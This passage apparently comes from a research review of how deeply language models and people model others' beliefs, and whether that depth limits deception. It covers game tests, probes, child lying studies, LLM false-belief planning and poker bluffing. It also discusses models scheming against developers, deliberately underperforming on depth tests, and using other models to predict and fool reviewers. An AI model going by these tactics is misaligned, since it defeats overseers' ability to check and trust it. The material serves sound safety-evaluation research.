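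- picking c − 3, which earns (c − 3) + 10 = c + 7
- picking c + 7, which earns (c + 7) + 3 = c + 10, but is possible only if *c* is 13 or less
- picking 20, which usually earns no bonus

If *c* is 14 or more, the first choice earns at least 21 and is best. If *c* is from 11 to 13, the second choice is best.

| Depth | Expects neighbours to pick | Picks | Expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – |
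| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

At depth 10 the player is back at 20, so a choice of 20 doesn't distinguish depth 10 from depth 0. In any game with a limited number of moves, the moves eventually repeat as depth increases. The jump from 11 to 18 makes it harder for a model to find the right move by continuing a pattern. A model that kept subtracting 3 after the first three steps would pick 8 at depth 4, which isn't the right move at any depth. In the three other games that Zhang and Sarkar used, the move changes by the same amount at almost every step, so continuing the pattern could give the right answer.

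They tested four models, first telling them the opponent's level. At depths from 1 to 10, three of the models (Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) chose exactly the right move in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41–54% of trials, but was within one level at least 91% of the time. Its individual steps were correct, and when it missed, it had usually stopped one step too soon.

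Sonnet's shortfall appeared when the required depth went above 4, where the instructions also changed. They described the thinking of shallower opponents in words, but for deeper opponents they gave the level as a number and the rule that each level best-responds to the one below. The error could therefore come from the change in wording. Supplying the rule also makes the task closer to repeating a calculation than to attributing beliefs. A high score shows that a model can carry a chain of best responses through ten steps, but not that it would do so without being given the rule.

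### Working out an opponent's depth

In a second condition, the models could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves but received no description of the opponent. The games other than Ring 11–20 were a modified 11–20 game, an auction in which both bidders pay their bids, and a game in which two players demand shares of a prize of 20. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct from past moves | Within one level from past moves |
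|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| Auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |

Part of the drop in the last two games comes from the scoring, although the drop looks like a failure to infer the opponent's depth. The program that generated the past moves chose higher-payoff moves more often, with each move's probability proportional to e^(10u), where *u* is its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. In the demand game, both players get what they asked for if their demands total 20 or less. Otherwise, the player with the smaller demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing.

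A depth-1 opponent expects a demand of 20, so its best demand is 19. But 18 and 17 would earn it almost as much, so it demands 19 only 41% of the time. Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the right reply because it is the best one against a player who always demands 19. Against the opponent's actual mix of demands, 18 earns an average of 5.9 and 15 earns 10.5, so a model that made the best use of the evidence would be marked wrong on this trial.

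In the auction, too, the bid that earns most against a depth-1 or depth-4 opponent is one higher than the bid marked correct, which may explain why so many answers were off by one. In the modified 11–20 game, the models faced a depth-9 opponent and asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as the models falling back on the depth-0 choice, but 70 earned more on average than the request marked correct, 50, which earned about 68.3. The results show that a model's score depends heavily on whether it knows the opponent's depth, but they are weaker evidence of how well the models worked that depth out.

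*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring forecasts and choices separately. The models tested played a two-choice version of hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs were known exactly at every round. GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's beliefs had about twice the error of answering "50%" every time. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best move in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. So GPT-5.4 could use a belief much better than it could infer one, although this comparison covered only 54 decisions, and using the belief may have required only a simple rule.

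An agent's win rate is a poor measure of how accurately it models its opponent. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves, and it won more against depth-2 opponents. But its forecasts of the opponent's next move still had 2.5 times the error of a constant 50% forecast. In a game with two choices, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same move, so a model can choose well even when its forecasts are very inaccurate.

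### Language models and people against the same opponents

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were programs like those in Buergi and colleagues' experiments, and the deepest had depth 1 [level 2]. Each opponent played 40 rounds, with a point added for a win and a point subtracted for a loss.

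GPT-5 was the only player that did better against deeper opponents. Its average score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each added level of opponent depth, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. GPT-5's choices fitted the pattern expected of a player who correctly reasons one step beyond each opponent. People's choices fitted this pattern well against the simplest opponent, partly against the next, and not at all against the deepest.

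The 80 people whose choices suggested that they could reason beyond the deepest opponent may still have recognised its level. Sohail and colleagues fitted the CHASE model to these people's choices, and by the last round it put the probability of the correct level above chance. But they did not measure people's beliefs directly. Buergi and colleagues had found that around 80% of people adapted to all three kinds of opponent, so the human result is not settled either.

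GPT-5 also had an advantage over the people because it could see the last ten rounds and take as long as it liked, whereas they had three seconds and had to rely on memory. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could adapt to a depth-1 opponent under these conditions. It can't show whether GPT-5 has a greater depth than people, or whether it could adapt to deeper opponents.

### Looking inside the model

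An answer or a move may hide what the model has worked out. Researchers therefore look for beliefs in its internal activity, which at each step is a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe is a formula that tries to read a fact from those numbers:

estimate = w · h + b

Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to give the best estimates on some examples, then test the formula on new ones. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can use steering, which adds a multiple of *w* to *h* to push the model towards a different belief, and see whether its behaviour changes.

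*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied both methods to three open models playing poker, a hidden-role game and simple games with two choices. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own statements about things such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card. The models also made poor use of their beliefs. In about 95% of the two-choice games, the best reply to the belief found by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play. Steering moved the models' play towards the intended belief in around 70% of those games, but it did no better than chance when one of the models played poker.

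One reason was a bias toward the label A. The models often gave the best move a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but chose it much less reliably when it was labelled B. Test scores can therefore be low for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues found that agents formed good beliefs but used them poorly, while Xie and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-5.4. But most opponents in the first study had a fixed strategy or a fixed card, whereas those in the second had beliefs that changed every round. GPT-5.4 also had time to reason before answering. Sobotka and colleagues report that the gap between belief and action largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

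Neither result measures depth beyond the first layers of belief. Sobotka and colleagues tested harder inferences with up to three "hops", and accuracy fell as they added hops. But a hop is a step of reasoning, such as working out an equilibrium from a table of payoffs, not a layer of belief. They probed for facts about the opponent, not for what the opponent believed about the model.

You et al. came closer to measuring nested beliefs in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They blocked each model's access to one paragraph of a story while it answered and measured how much less likely its answer became. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made the answer about 18 million times less likely in Gemma and 180,000 times less likely in Qwen. Hiding a paragraph that settled one of the earlier layers of belief reduced the answer's likelihood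 by less than a factor of two.

On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a question with fewer layers, as if the model had stopped partway along the chain. In these cases, the paragraph that answered the shorter question usually had the most effect on the model's answer, while the paragraph with the correct answer had almost none.

In the story about the cake, this would mean that a model answering "cupboard" looks straight back to the first event without checking where Ann thinks Ben thinks the cake is. It would then be giving a third-order answer without building three layers. But the experiment only stopped the model from looking back from the question, so the model could already have combined the layers while reading the story.

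### Why the measures disagree

The two DeepSeek results at the start of this section came from different tasks under different conditions. In the story test, the model had to work out who knew what and answer without extended thinking. In the games, it received the opponent's level and could reason before moving. The two scores could therefore both be accurate.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly change how a model plays. Sohail and colleagues also had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 shirked about 95% of the time. When it had to predict the employer's choice first, it earned about as much as people did, and its choices fitted those of a depth-1 player [second-order beliefs], who considers how the employer will react. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also classified as depth-1 after the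 same change, although its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. The classification describes a model's choices, which can fit the depth-1 pattern even when its beliefs are inaccurate.

The answer format can also affect scores. Claude Opus 5.5 got 35.2% of the certified questions in HOPTOM's narratives right when it wrote its own answers, and 89.2% when it chose from seven options. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better with the options. A list of options can help a model rule out wrong answers, so You et al. rely mainly on the scores for written answers.

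**The expected opponent.** Like people, models don't always reason as deeply as they can. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) found that several models could follow much longer chains of reasoning when told to, but usually stopped at depth 3 or 4 when free to choose. In the guessing game, OpenAI's o3, an older model, typically stopped at depth 2 against human opponents but played the equilibrium against language models. A test that doesn't specify the opponent therefore partly measures what the model assumes about it.

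**Memorised games.** The guessing game and the original 11–20 game appear in many papers and textbooks, so a model may simply recall the usual answers. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers in the 11–20 game so that the published solution would be wrong. They also cite work in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in payoffs made it a bad one. To avoid the same problem, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used a table of payoffs with no story or name.

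**Statistical extrapolation.** A model can also improve over several rounds by continuing a trend. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5 decide whether to join a project whose value grew with the number of participants. The price of joining changed each round. A fully rational player would consider only the current price, so the order of past prices wouldn't affect its decision.

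When prices rose steadily and the value of joining depended strongly on others, seeing three past rounds cut the models' average error in the number who joined from 11.1 to 5.6. When prices swung up and down by shrinking amounts, the error was 14.2, about the same as when the models made a single decision with no history (14.0). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly extrapolating.

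Their own figures make this less clear, because history still helped when the swings grew larger, reducing the error to 8.8 even without a steady trend. Their standard of correct play is also an equilibrium among fully rational players, so a model that rightly expected others to reason less deeply would depart from it and look worse.

**Deliberate underperformance.** A model that recognises a test and expects a high score to bring restrictions has a reason to answer badly. A model may also stop at depth 3 against people because that is the best way to play against them, and scores alone may not distinguish the two cases. This is a particular problem for depth tests because they are meant to find models that can work out what an examiner will conclude from their answers.

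### What a sound measurement would report

A single number for a model's depth hides most of this variation. A better report would give the score at each depth and the test conditions, such as thinking time, available tools and answer format. It should also define what score counts as reaching a depth. For example, GPT-6 Sol answered 32.5% of HOPTOM's fourth-order questions correctly, which is well short of mastery but too many to rule out fourth-order ability.

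Each layer of belief in a question should depend on a separate event, and no shorter question should have the same answer. On certified questions of the second order and above, Gemma and Qwen got 64% and 56% right when a shorter question had the same answer, and about 10% when none did. First-order questions about the same stories would show how many errors come from losing track of the plot.

For games, the report should show that each depth leads to a different move, and that a model can't find these moves by continuing a simple pattern. It should separate three abilities: working out the opponent's beliefs, predicting its next move, and choosing a good reply. The examiner should compare the reply with the best one given the evidence the model had, so that sensible caution about a noisy opponent doesn't count as shallow reasoning. Repeating the game with human, machine and unnamed opponents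 would show how much the model adjusts its depth to its opponent.

The relative-depth claim compares an agent with its target, so the likely targets should take the same test under the same conditions. For example, if the model can reread the story, people should be able to reread it too. A human overseer who uses a record-keeping program may also be a very different target from one who doesn't.

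Probing a model's internals can add to such a report by revealing a belief that the model's answers don't show. Failing to find a belief is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the probe may target the wrong part of the model or the wrong pattern.

Every measure in this section gives better evidence for a lower limit on a model's depth than for an upper one. A model that reliably passes a well-designed test at depth 4 has at least that depth under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability, the right prompt, the right tool or the motive to succeed. The claim that depth limits deception needs an upper limit on depth. The closest substitute is the best score a model reaches after a serious attempt to raise it with longer thinking, better tools and practice on similar questions. Even that limit is provisional, because a new method may raise the score. HOPTRACE raised accuracy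 on fifth-order questions to 81.0%, from 42.5% with the best prompting method, without changing the models.

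## Whether deception rises with depth in children and language models

Testing the scaling claim requires knowing which agents model beliefs more deeply and whether they deceive better, but not the maximum depth any of them can reach. However, agents that model beliefs more deeply tend to be better at other things too. An eight-year-old who can follow "Ann thinks Ben thinks" also talks better, remembers more and has more self-control than a four-year-old, and all of these help with lying.

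Good evidence would therefore come from studies that compare agents or conditions that differ in depth but not in general ability, and that measure whether the deception succeeds. Studies of simulated agents come close, because a programmer can change an agent's depth and nothing else. Researchers can't do this with children or language models, and even the best studies of them fail to meet at least one of these three requirements.

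### Theory of mind and lying in childhood

Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. Children who scored higher on theory-of-mind tests tended to lie more and lie better, but the correlation was only 0.23. The two measures therefore share about 5% of their variation (0.23 squared).

First-order tests predicted lying better than second-order tests did. This is compatible with the scaling claim, because most childhood lies need only depth 1. A boy who denies eating a biscuit has to know that his father could believe him. Depth 2 helps him only if his father is suspicious. Similarly, the depth-2 sender in the announcement game tells the same lie as the depth-1 sender.

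The link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously. In a common test, an adult tells a child not to peek at a toy, leaves the room, and later asks whether the child looked. Many children who peeked say no. The adult then asks what the toy is, and a child who names it gives the lie away. To avoid this, the child must consider what the adult would expect an honest child to know. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes earlier research in which first-order understanding predicted whether preschoolers lied, and second-order understanding predicted whether they could keep up the lie. This is the clearest sign in the childhood research that a second level of depth helps with deception.

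None of these correlations controls for general ability. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (2014), another meta-analysis, found that early executive function (skills such as self-control and working memory) predicts later understanding of false beliefs, but not the reverse. Self-control could therefore help children both understand beliefs and lie.

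Following the same children over time helps separate these explanations. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting shortly before their fourth birthdays. Children lied more later if they had good self-control and understood both that people want different things and that someone who has not seen something may not know it. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. A girl who realises only that nobody saw her break a cup already has a reason to deny breaking it.

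### Training children to think about other minds

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) reports an experiment on three-year-olds who had not been lying. The researchers identified these children with a hide-and-seek game that had stickers as prizes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. They then taught some of the children about mental states and others about physical concepts. The children taught about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month.

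This is good evidence that the first level matters. Both groups had lessons, so extra attention from adults can't easily explain the difference. But the training covered several ideas about minds at once, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that false belief may not have been the important one.

In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train the next levels in 66 children aged 9 and 10. A randomly chosen half spent four weekly sessions on stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, jokes and double bluffs. They discussed what each character thought, including what one thought about another's thoughts. In one story, a boy has hidden the last chocolate in one of two cupboards, and a friend who expects him to mislead her asks where it is. The other half of the children read stories about physical events.

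To test lying, an adult gave each child a disappointing present, such as a rubbish bag or a crumpled piece of paper, and asked whether the child liked it. Children scored one point for saying yes and another for supporting that answer with a plausible explanation. All 66 had told the truth before the training.

| Average score | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of stories (0–8), trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
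| Understanding of stories (0–8), comparison group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Lying (0–2), trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Lying (0–2), comparison group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The effect on lying remained after Gao and colleagues controlled for working memory, self-control, literacy and family wealth. However, each group had its own teacher and met as a single class, so the teacher or the mood of the class could have contributed to the effect. The trained group also wrote their own stories, and the comparison group did not.

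Pretending to like a present takes only depth 1, which children of this age normally have already, so the training probably didn't make the lie possible. It may have made the children more willing to lie by drawing their attention to how the adult would feel.

A double bluff is a better test of whether children need the deeper levels. *Individual and Contextual Factors Involved in School-Age Children's Self-Serving Dishonest Behavior* (Prodan, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Liyang Sai, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues in which children aged 4 to 6 hid a coin from an opponent. Some children as young as four pointed to the coin's real location to mislead the opponent. Reasoning as Pavel does takes depth 3, yet the children's success was unrelated to their scores on second-order false-belief tests, which need only depth 2. It was related only to an easier skill, recognising that one person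 may not know what another knows.

Prodan suggests that a deceiver who meets the same opponent repeatedly can adjust to the opponent's behaviour, which takes less reasoning about minds. If so, these children are like Pavel after he has learned Trofim's habit, and they are a real-life problem for the ceiling claim.

### Deception in autism

Many autistic people find false-belief tests difficult, so comparing autistic and non-autistic people is another way to study the link between belief modelling and deception. The groups can also differ in language, executive function and attention to social cues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of belief modelling.

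*Deceptive behaviour in autism* (Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies. Autistic children generally deceived less often and less successfully than non-autistic children, but the results varied widely. In one study, 14 autistic adolescents and adults hid an object and could mislead an opponent by laying false trails, erasing real ones and lying. Six succeeded, but only two of those six could then predict where the opponent would look, compared with 12 of the 15 non-autistic children who succeeded.

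Four people deceived an opponent but could not say what the opponent would do as a result. They may have learned which actions won the game, or understood more than they could put into words. Another study found a much smaller gap. Ten of its 12 autistic participants succeeded, and seven of those ten predicted the effect correctly.

Researchers have also tested whether autistic children's difficulty comes from reasoning about beliefs or from self-control. In one game, a child can see a prize in one of two boxes and wins it by pointing to the other. If the difficulty came from reasoning about the opponent's beliefs, removing the opponent should have made the game easier. It did not, which suggests that the hard part was resisting the urge to point at the prize.

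A different study suggests the opposite. Autistic children could physically prevent an opponent from reaching a reward, but they did worse than other children at misleading the opponent by lying or pointing. Poor self-control is less likely to explain this difficulty, since they had managed the physical version.

The results differ again in adults. In one experiment, autistic adults deceived a computer opponent as successfully as other adults did, and they chose to deceive more often when it was optional. The autistic adults had above-average IQs, and Bagnall and colleagues suggest that some autistic people compensate with deliberate reasoning, working memory and past experience. But a computer has no beliefs to mislead, so the game may have tested the skills used in deception rather than deception itself.

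### Language models that control what others see

Early tests of deception in language models resembled the experiments with children. In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff gave models short scenarios, including one in which a burglar asks where an expensive object is. Keller and Eisenmann report that larger models of the time, such as GPT-4, could carry out deceptive strategies in these scenarios. In second-order versions the target expects a lie, so a plain lie may fail. These tests varied the depth of belief modelling a task required, but the models' own depth was unknown. The burglar was also a character in the prompt, with no beliefs to measure.

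*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests models on planning actions rather than choosing answers. A model receives a list of goals, such as getting Olivia into the cafeteria and a laptop into the reception while she still believes the laptop is in the break room.

The model can only move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers, and change properties such as a laptop's charge, so it can't tell Olivia anything. People believe what they have seen. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and move the laptop to reception while she is away.

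Slater and colleagues combined 120 sets of goals with five settings, including a hotel and a military base, to make 600 tasks. Some goals involve second-order beliefs, such as making Olivia believe that Liam believes something. In 160 tasks every belief is true, and in the other 440 at least one is false. Six models tried every task, and 40 people tried 15 each in a visual version where they dragged people and objects around. The models also answered questions about stories in which someone had already achieved the same goals.

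| | True-belief goals achieved | False-belief goals achieved | All questions right about the same false-belief goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0% | 7.3% |

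The two Haiku models, the oldest and weakest of the six, are the best evidence for the scaling claim. They achieved true-belief goals about as often as people did, so they could move things around competently. But they rarely answered the questions about false beliefs correctly and almost never created a false belief. This comparison only partly controls for general ability, because a planner can often produce true beliefs by letting everyone watch, whereas creating a false belief takes more moves in the right order.

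Among the four stronger models, the pattern disappears. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but created the fewest false beliefs, while GPT-5 answered the fewest correctly and created the most. GPT-5 also did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether or not they had answered a goal's questions correctly. It achieved 82% of the false-belief goals whose questions it had got right and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong, compared with 52% and 31% for Claude. Four models with similar question scores are too few to show that depth is irrelevant, but something other than the ability to answer these questions explains why some created more false beliefs than others.

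Second-order beliefs were harder than first-order ones for the older models. For people and the newer models, the two were about equally difficult, so the second layer was not what limited them.

Slater and colleagues regard the better results on true beliefs as a good sign for alignment, since models may find honest tasks easier than deceptive ones. But the gap was only eight percentage points for GPT-5, compared with 35 for people. Olivia also goes wherever the model sends her without wondering why, so none of the tasks needs the extra depth that deceiving a suspicious target would require.

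### Poker with and without notes

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) studied deception against opponents who can respond. Three agents, all running Claude Sonnet, played 100 hands of Texas hold'em in each of 20 sessions. They could keep notes between hands in half of the sessions and received advice on poker strategy in half, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

Lin and Hou rated the agents' models of their opponents from 0 to 5. At level 3, an agent typically writes in its notes that an opponent who stops betting at a certain point is probably weak. At level 5, an agent might write that an opponent knows the agent plays cautiously, so a bluff will work. Lin and Hou also distinguished ordinary bluffs from those an agent made because its model of the opponent predicted a fold.

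| Notes | Strategy advice | Average highest level | Hands with an ordinary bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3.0 | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| yes | no | 2.8 | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| no | yes | 0 | 14.0% | 0% |
| no | no | 0 | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that persistent memory is both necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge. The complete split between the conditions is unlikely to be chance, but it may partly reflect the method. The raters judged an agent's level from its saved notes, and the agents without memory were forbidden to write any. A score of 0 could therefore mean that an agent had no model of its opponents or that it had one but didn't write it down. Lin and Hou acknowledge this difference in instructions and propose a further condition in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't save the result.

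Memory is also different from depth. One agent wrote that an opponent, Doyle, "folds to aggression on the turn" (the fourth shared card), then raised three times with a weak hand until he folded. The agent could do this by recording Doyle's habit, without considering what he believed. The note about a cautious reputation, by contrast, involves nested belief and corresponds to depth 2.

Strategy advice increased bluffs based on opponent models from 11.6% to 18.2% of hands, although the measured depth of those models barely changed. In that comparison, deception rose with knowledge of the game.

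The figures count attempts at deception, so they don't show whether deeper agents deceived more successfully. The gap between the richest and poorest player was roughly twice as large with notes and advice as with advice alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents' descriptions of their opponents were right 55% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Because all three players ran the same model under the same conditions, no deeper agent played against a shallower one.

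### Stronger models and general capability

Social-deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon can pit models of different strength against each other and produce a clear winner. If strong models usually fool weak ones when they play the werewolf, deeper belief modelling is one possible reason. But a werewolf also has to remember who accused whom, keep its story consistent and argue persuasively, and a stronger model is likely to be better at all of these. A weak villager might also lose because it has lost track of the conversation.

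Researchers could try to remove the effect of general capability statistically. Let *r* be the correlation between models' depth scores and their success as werewolves, *p* the correlation between depth and general capability, and *q* the correlation between success and general capability. The correlation that remains among equally capable models is

(r − p·q) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

If *r* is 0.7 and both *p* and *q* are 0.8, the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. Depth then accounts for about 3% of the remaining variation in success.

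Adjusting for general capability can remove too little or too much. A poor measure of capability would leave some of its influence in the result. But understanding other minds may be part of general capability, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the effect it is meant to isolate. Ranking models by their game results can't show whether either error has occurred, however many models are included.

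Comparing a model with a trained copy of itself avoids much of the problem. Xiao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B. They rewarded it for correctly estimating what each attacker knew, and its success at fooling attackers roughly tripled. This is the strongest evidence from language models that better modelling of a target improves deception. But the training made the model's estimates more accurate without necessarily adding a level of depth, and practice in the same kind of conversation may also have improved other skills.

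### Ability and inclination

How often an agent deceives successfully depends on how often it tries as well as how well it does it:

rate of successful deception = chance of trying × chance of succeeding when it tries

Depth could affect how often an agent's attempts at deception succeed, but a depth score doesn't indicate whether the agent will try. An agent that tries to deceive on 2% of occasions and succeeds in 90% of attempts deceives someone on 1.8% of occasions. A clumsier agent that tries on 40% of occasions and succeeds in 30% of attempts deceives someone on 12%.

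People with similar abilities can differ greatly in their willingness to lie. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research in which some people told the truth whatever the payoff, while others lied whatever happened. In the studies that Bagnall and colleagues reviewed, some autistic adults described a moral or even physical aversion to deceiving, and others hid their diagnosis to protect themselves from stigma.

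Studies of children often don't separate the ability to lie from the willingness to lie. A child who admits to disliking a present may be unable to lie or may prefer to be honest. Better understanding of minds can also reduce the need to lie. In one study of a guessing game, preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores were less likely to cheat, so fewer of them had cheating to lie about.

The tests of language models have the same limitation. Slater and colleagues assigned the models the goal of producing the false beliefs, so their results show what models can do when asked, but not whether they would choose to deceive. The poker agents were not told to deceive, but bluffing is an accepted part of poker, so a model that bluffs may still be honest with a user.

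### The missing experiment

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tried to change a model's depth without changing anything else about it. Two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, and only the first agent knows which one contains a reward. In the competitive version, the first agent wins if the second ends up closer to the empty box.

The prompt sets the first agent's depth. At depth 0, the agent acts on its own preferences without considering how the other agent will interpret its behaviour, so it should walk towards the reward and give the location away. At depth 1, it considers what the other agent believes and should try to lead that agent to the empty box. Yan and colleagues tested 11 models that process images and text. The depth instructions did not reliably change the models' behaviour in the expected way.

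We can learn little about depth from that, because many of the models could barely play. Some hardly moved, and others kept choosing the same box. All were small, with no more than 15 billion parameters. Telling a model to reason at a certain depth may also have no effect on the depth it uses.

A hybrid system with a built-in theory-of-mind module did respond to the depth setting. In the competitive game, the second agent nearly always followed the hybrid's movements and gaze at depth 0, and tended to go against them at depth 1. Yan and colleagues interpret this as successful deception. But at depth 1 the hybrid still looked mostly towards the reward, so the second agent lost because it distrusted accurate signals, not because it followed false ones. The hybrid's designers also specified by hand how the module uses beliefs, so the result shows that this design can change its behaviour with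 depth, but a model trained in the usual way might not.

A better experiment would start with identical copies of a capable model. Researchers would train some copies on stories with questions about nested beliefs, where each layer of belief depends on a separate event. They would train the rest on equally long stories with equally complicated questions about physical events. They would then check that the first group could track more layers of belief than before, and that the two groups still matched in memory, planning and persuasion.

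All the copies would receive the same instruction to deceive, which would keep inclination roughly constant. Their targets would be programs of known depth, including suspicious ones, in games that neither group had practised. Success would mean that the target ended up with the intended false belief and acted on it. Each copy would also do planning tasks that involve no other minds, to catch any general improvement. The effect of depth would then be

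(D₁ − D₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

where D is the success rate at deception, P is the success rate at planning, and 1 and 0 stand for the copies with and without the nested-belief training. If deception rose from 40% to 60% and planning from 70% to 75%, the estimate would be 15 percentage points. A set of honest goals with equally nested beliefs would show whether depth helps with deception in particular or with influencing beliefs in general.

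Researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, disrupting the parts of a model that it uses for nested beliefs and testing whether its deception becomes less effective while its planning stays intact. If deception became more effective as depth increased and less effective as depth decreased, an accidental benefit of the training would be a much less likely explanation.

The same design could distinguish between the three claims. Under the scaling claim, success would rise with depth on average. Under the ceiling claim, double bluffs against suspicious targets would almost never work until the copies reached depth 3. Under the relative-depth claim, a deeper copy would lose its advantage against an equally deep target.

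## Whether depth can serve as a risk threshold

Developers have to decide whether to train and release models before anyone has run such an experiment. If depth does limit deception, a depth test might help them decide. A model that scored below its overseers (the people and programs that check its work) would be unable to deceive them, so the developer could rely on it without first determining its goals.

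Researchers already make arguments of this kind about other capabilities. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) set out a "scheming inability safety case" in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Scheming here means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's intentions, and a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Five of their tests measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Another eleven measure situational awareness, which they define as a model's ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment in pursuit of a goal.

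Phuong and colleagues believe that scheming requires both abilities, so a model that fails the tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the leading models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

### The inability argument

The same argument for depth compares two numbers. Let *K* be the greatest depth the agent can use, and *m* the depth of its overseer. If an agent can deceive only those shallower than itself, it needs *K* to be greater than *m*. A developer who shows that *K* is no greater than *m* has shown that the agent can't deceive that overseer. This conclusion depends on four premises:

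1. An agent needs more depth than its overseer to deceive it.
2. The test finds the greatest depth that the agent can use.
3. The developer knows how deep the overseers are.
4. Tools, notes and other agents don't give the agent more depth in use than it had in the test.

The first premise is too strong even in the announcement game. A depth-1 sender lies, and a depth-1 receiver believes the lie because it expects honesty, so the sender wins without being deeper. The developer could allow for this by requiring overseers who are at least one level deeper than the agent, but that would not address the agents described earlier that deceive by habit or training. The developer could also limit the premise to deceptions the agent has never practised. But training on human approval gives a model practice with people much like its overseers, so the developer could not assume that deceiving them would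 be new to it.

The second premise requires an upper limit on the agent's depth, but tests mostly provide lower limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single attempt to bring out a model's capabilities "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". The certified story questions show why, since leading models answered them far better when they could think at length.

A model might also fail a depth test on purpose. Unless training has already taught it to answer badly, this takes at least depth 1, because the model has to expect the examiner to draw a false conclusion from its answers. A low score is therefore most believable for a model that can't represent the examiner's beliefs at all. Models with greater depth may be able to score low deliberately, and these are the models about which a developer would most want reassurance.

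The fourth premise fails for any agent that can get help. An agent could write ten versions of a message, ask another language model how a reviewer would react to each, and send the most convincing one. The other model would do the reasoning about the reviewer's beliefs. Developers can reduce this problem by testing the agent with the help it is likely to have. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, commits the company to giving models suitable supporting software and computing power during its tests. Such a test measures the whole system, though, and the developer has to repeat it when the tools change.

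### How deep the overseers are

The developer needs an estimate of human depth for the third premise. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average depth of 1.5, 81% of people have a depth of 2 or less, so an agent of depth 3 is deeper than 81% of people. The table shows the share of people shallower than the agent under this and other estimates.

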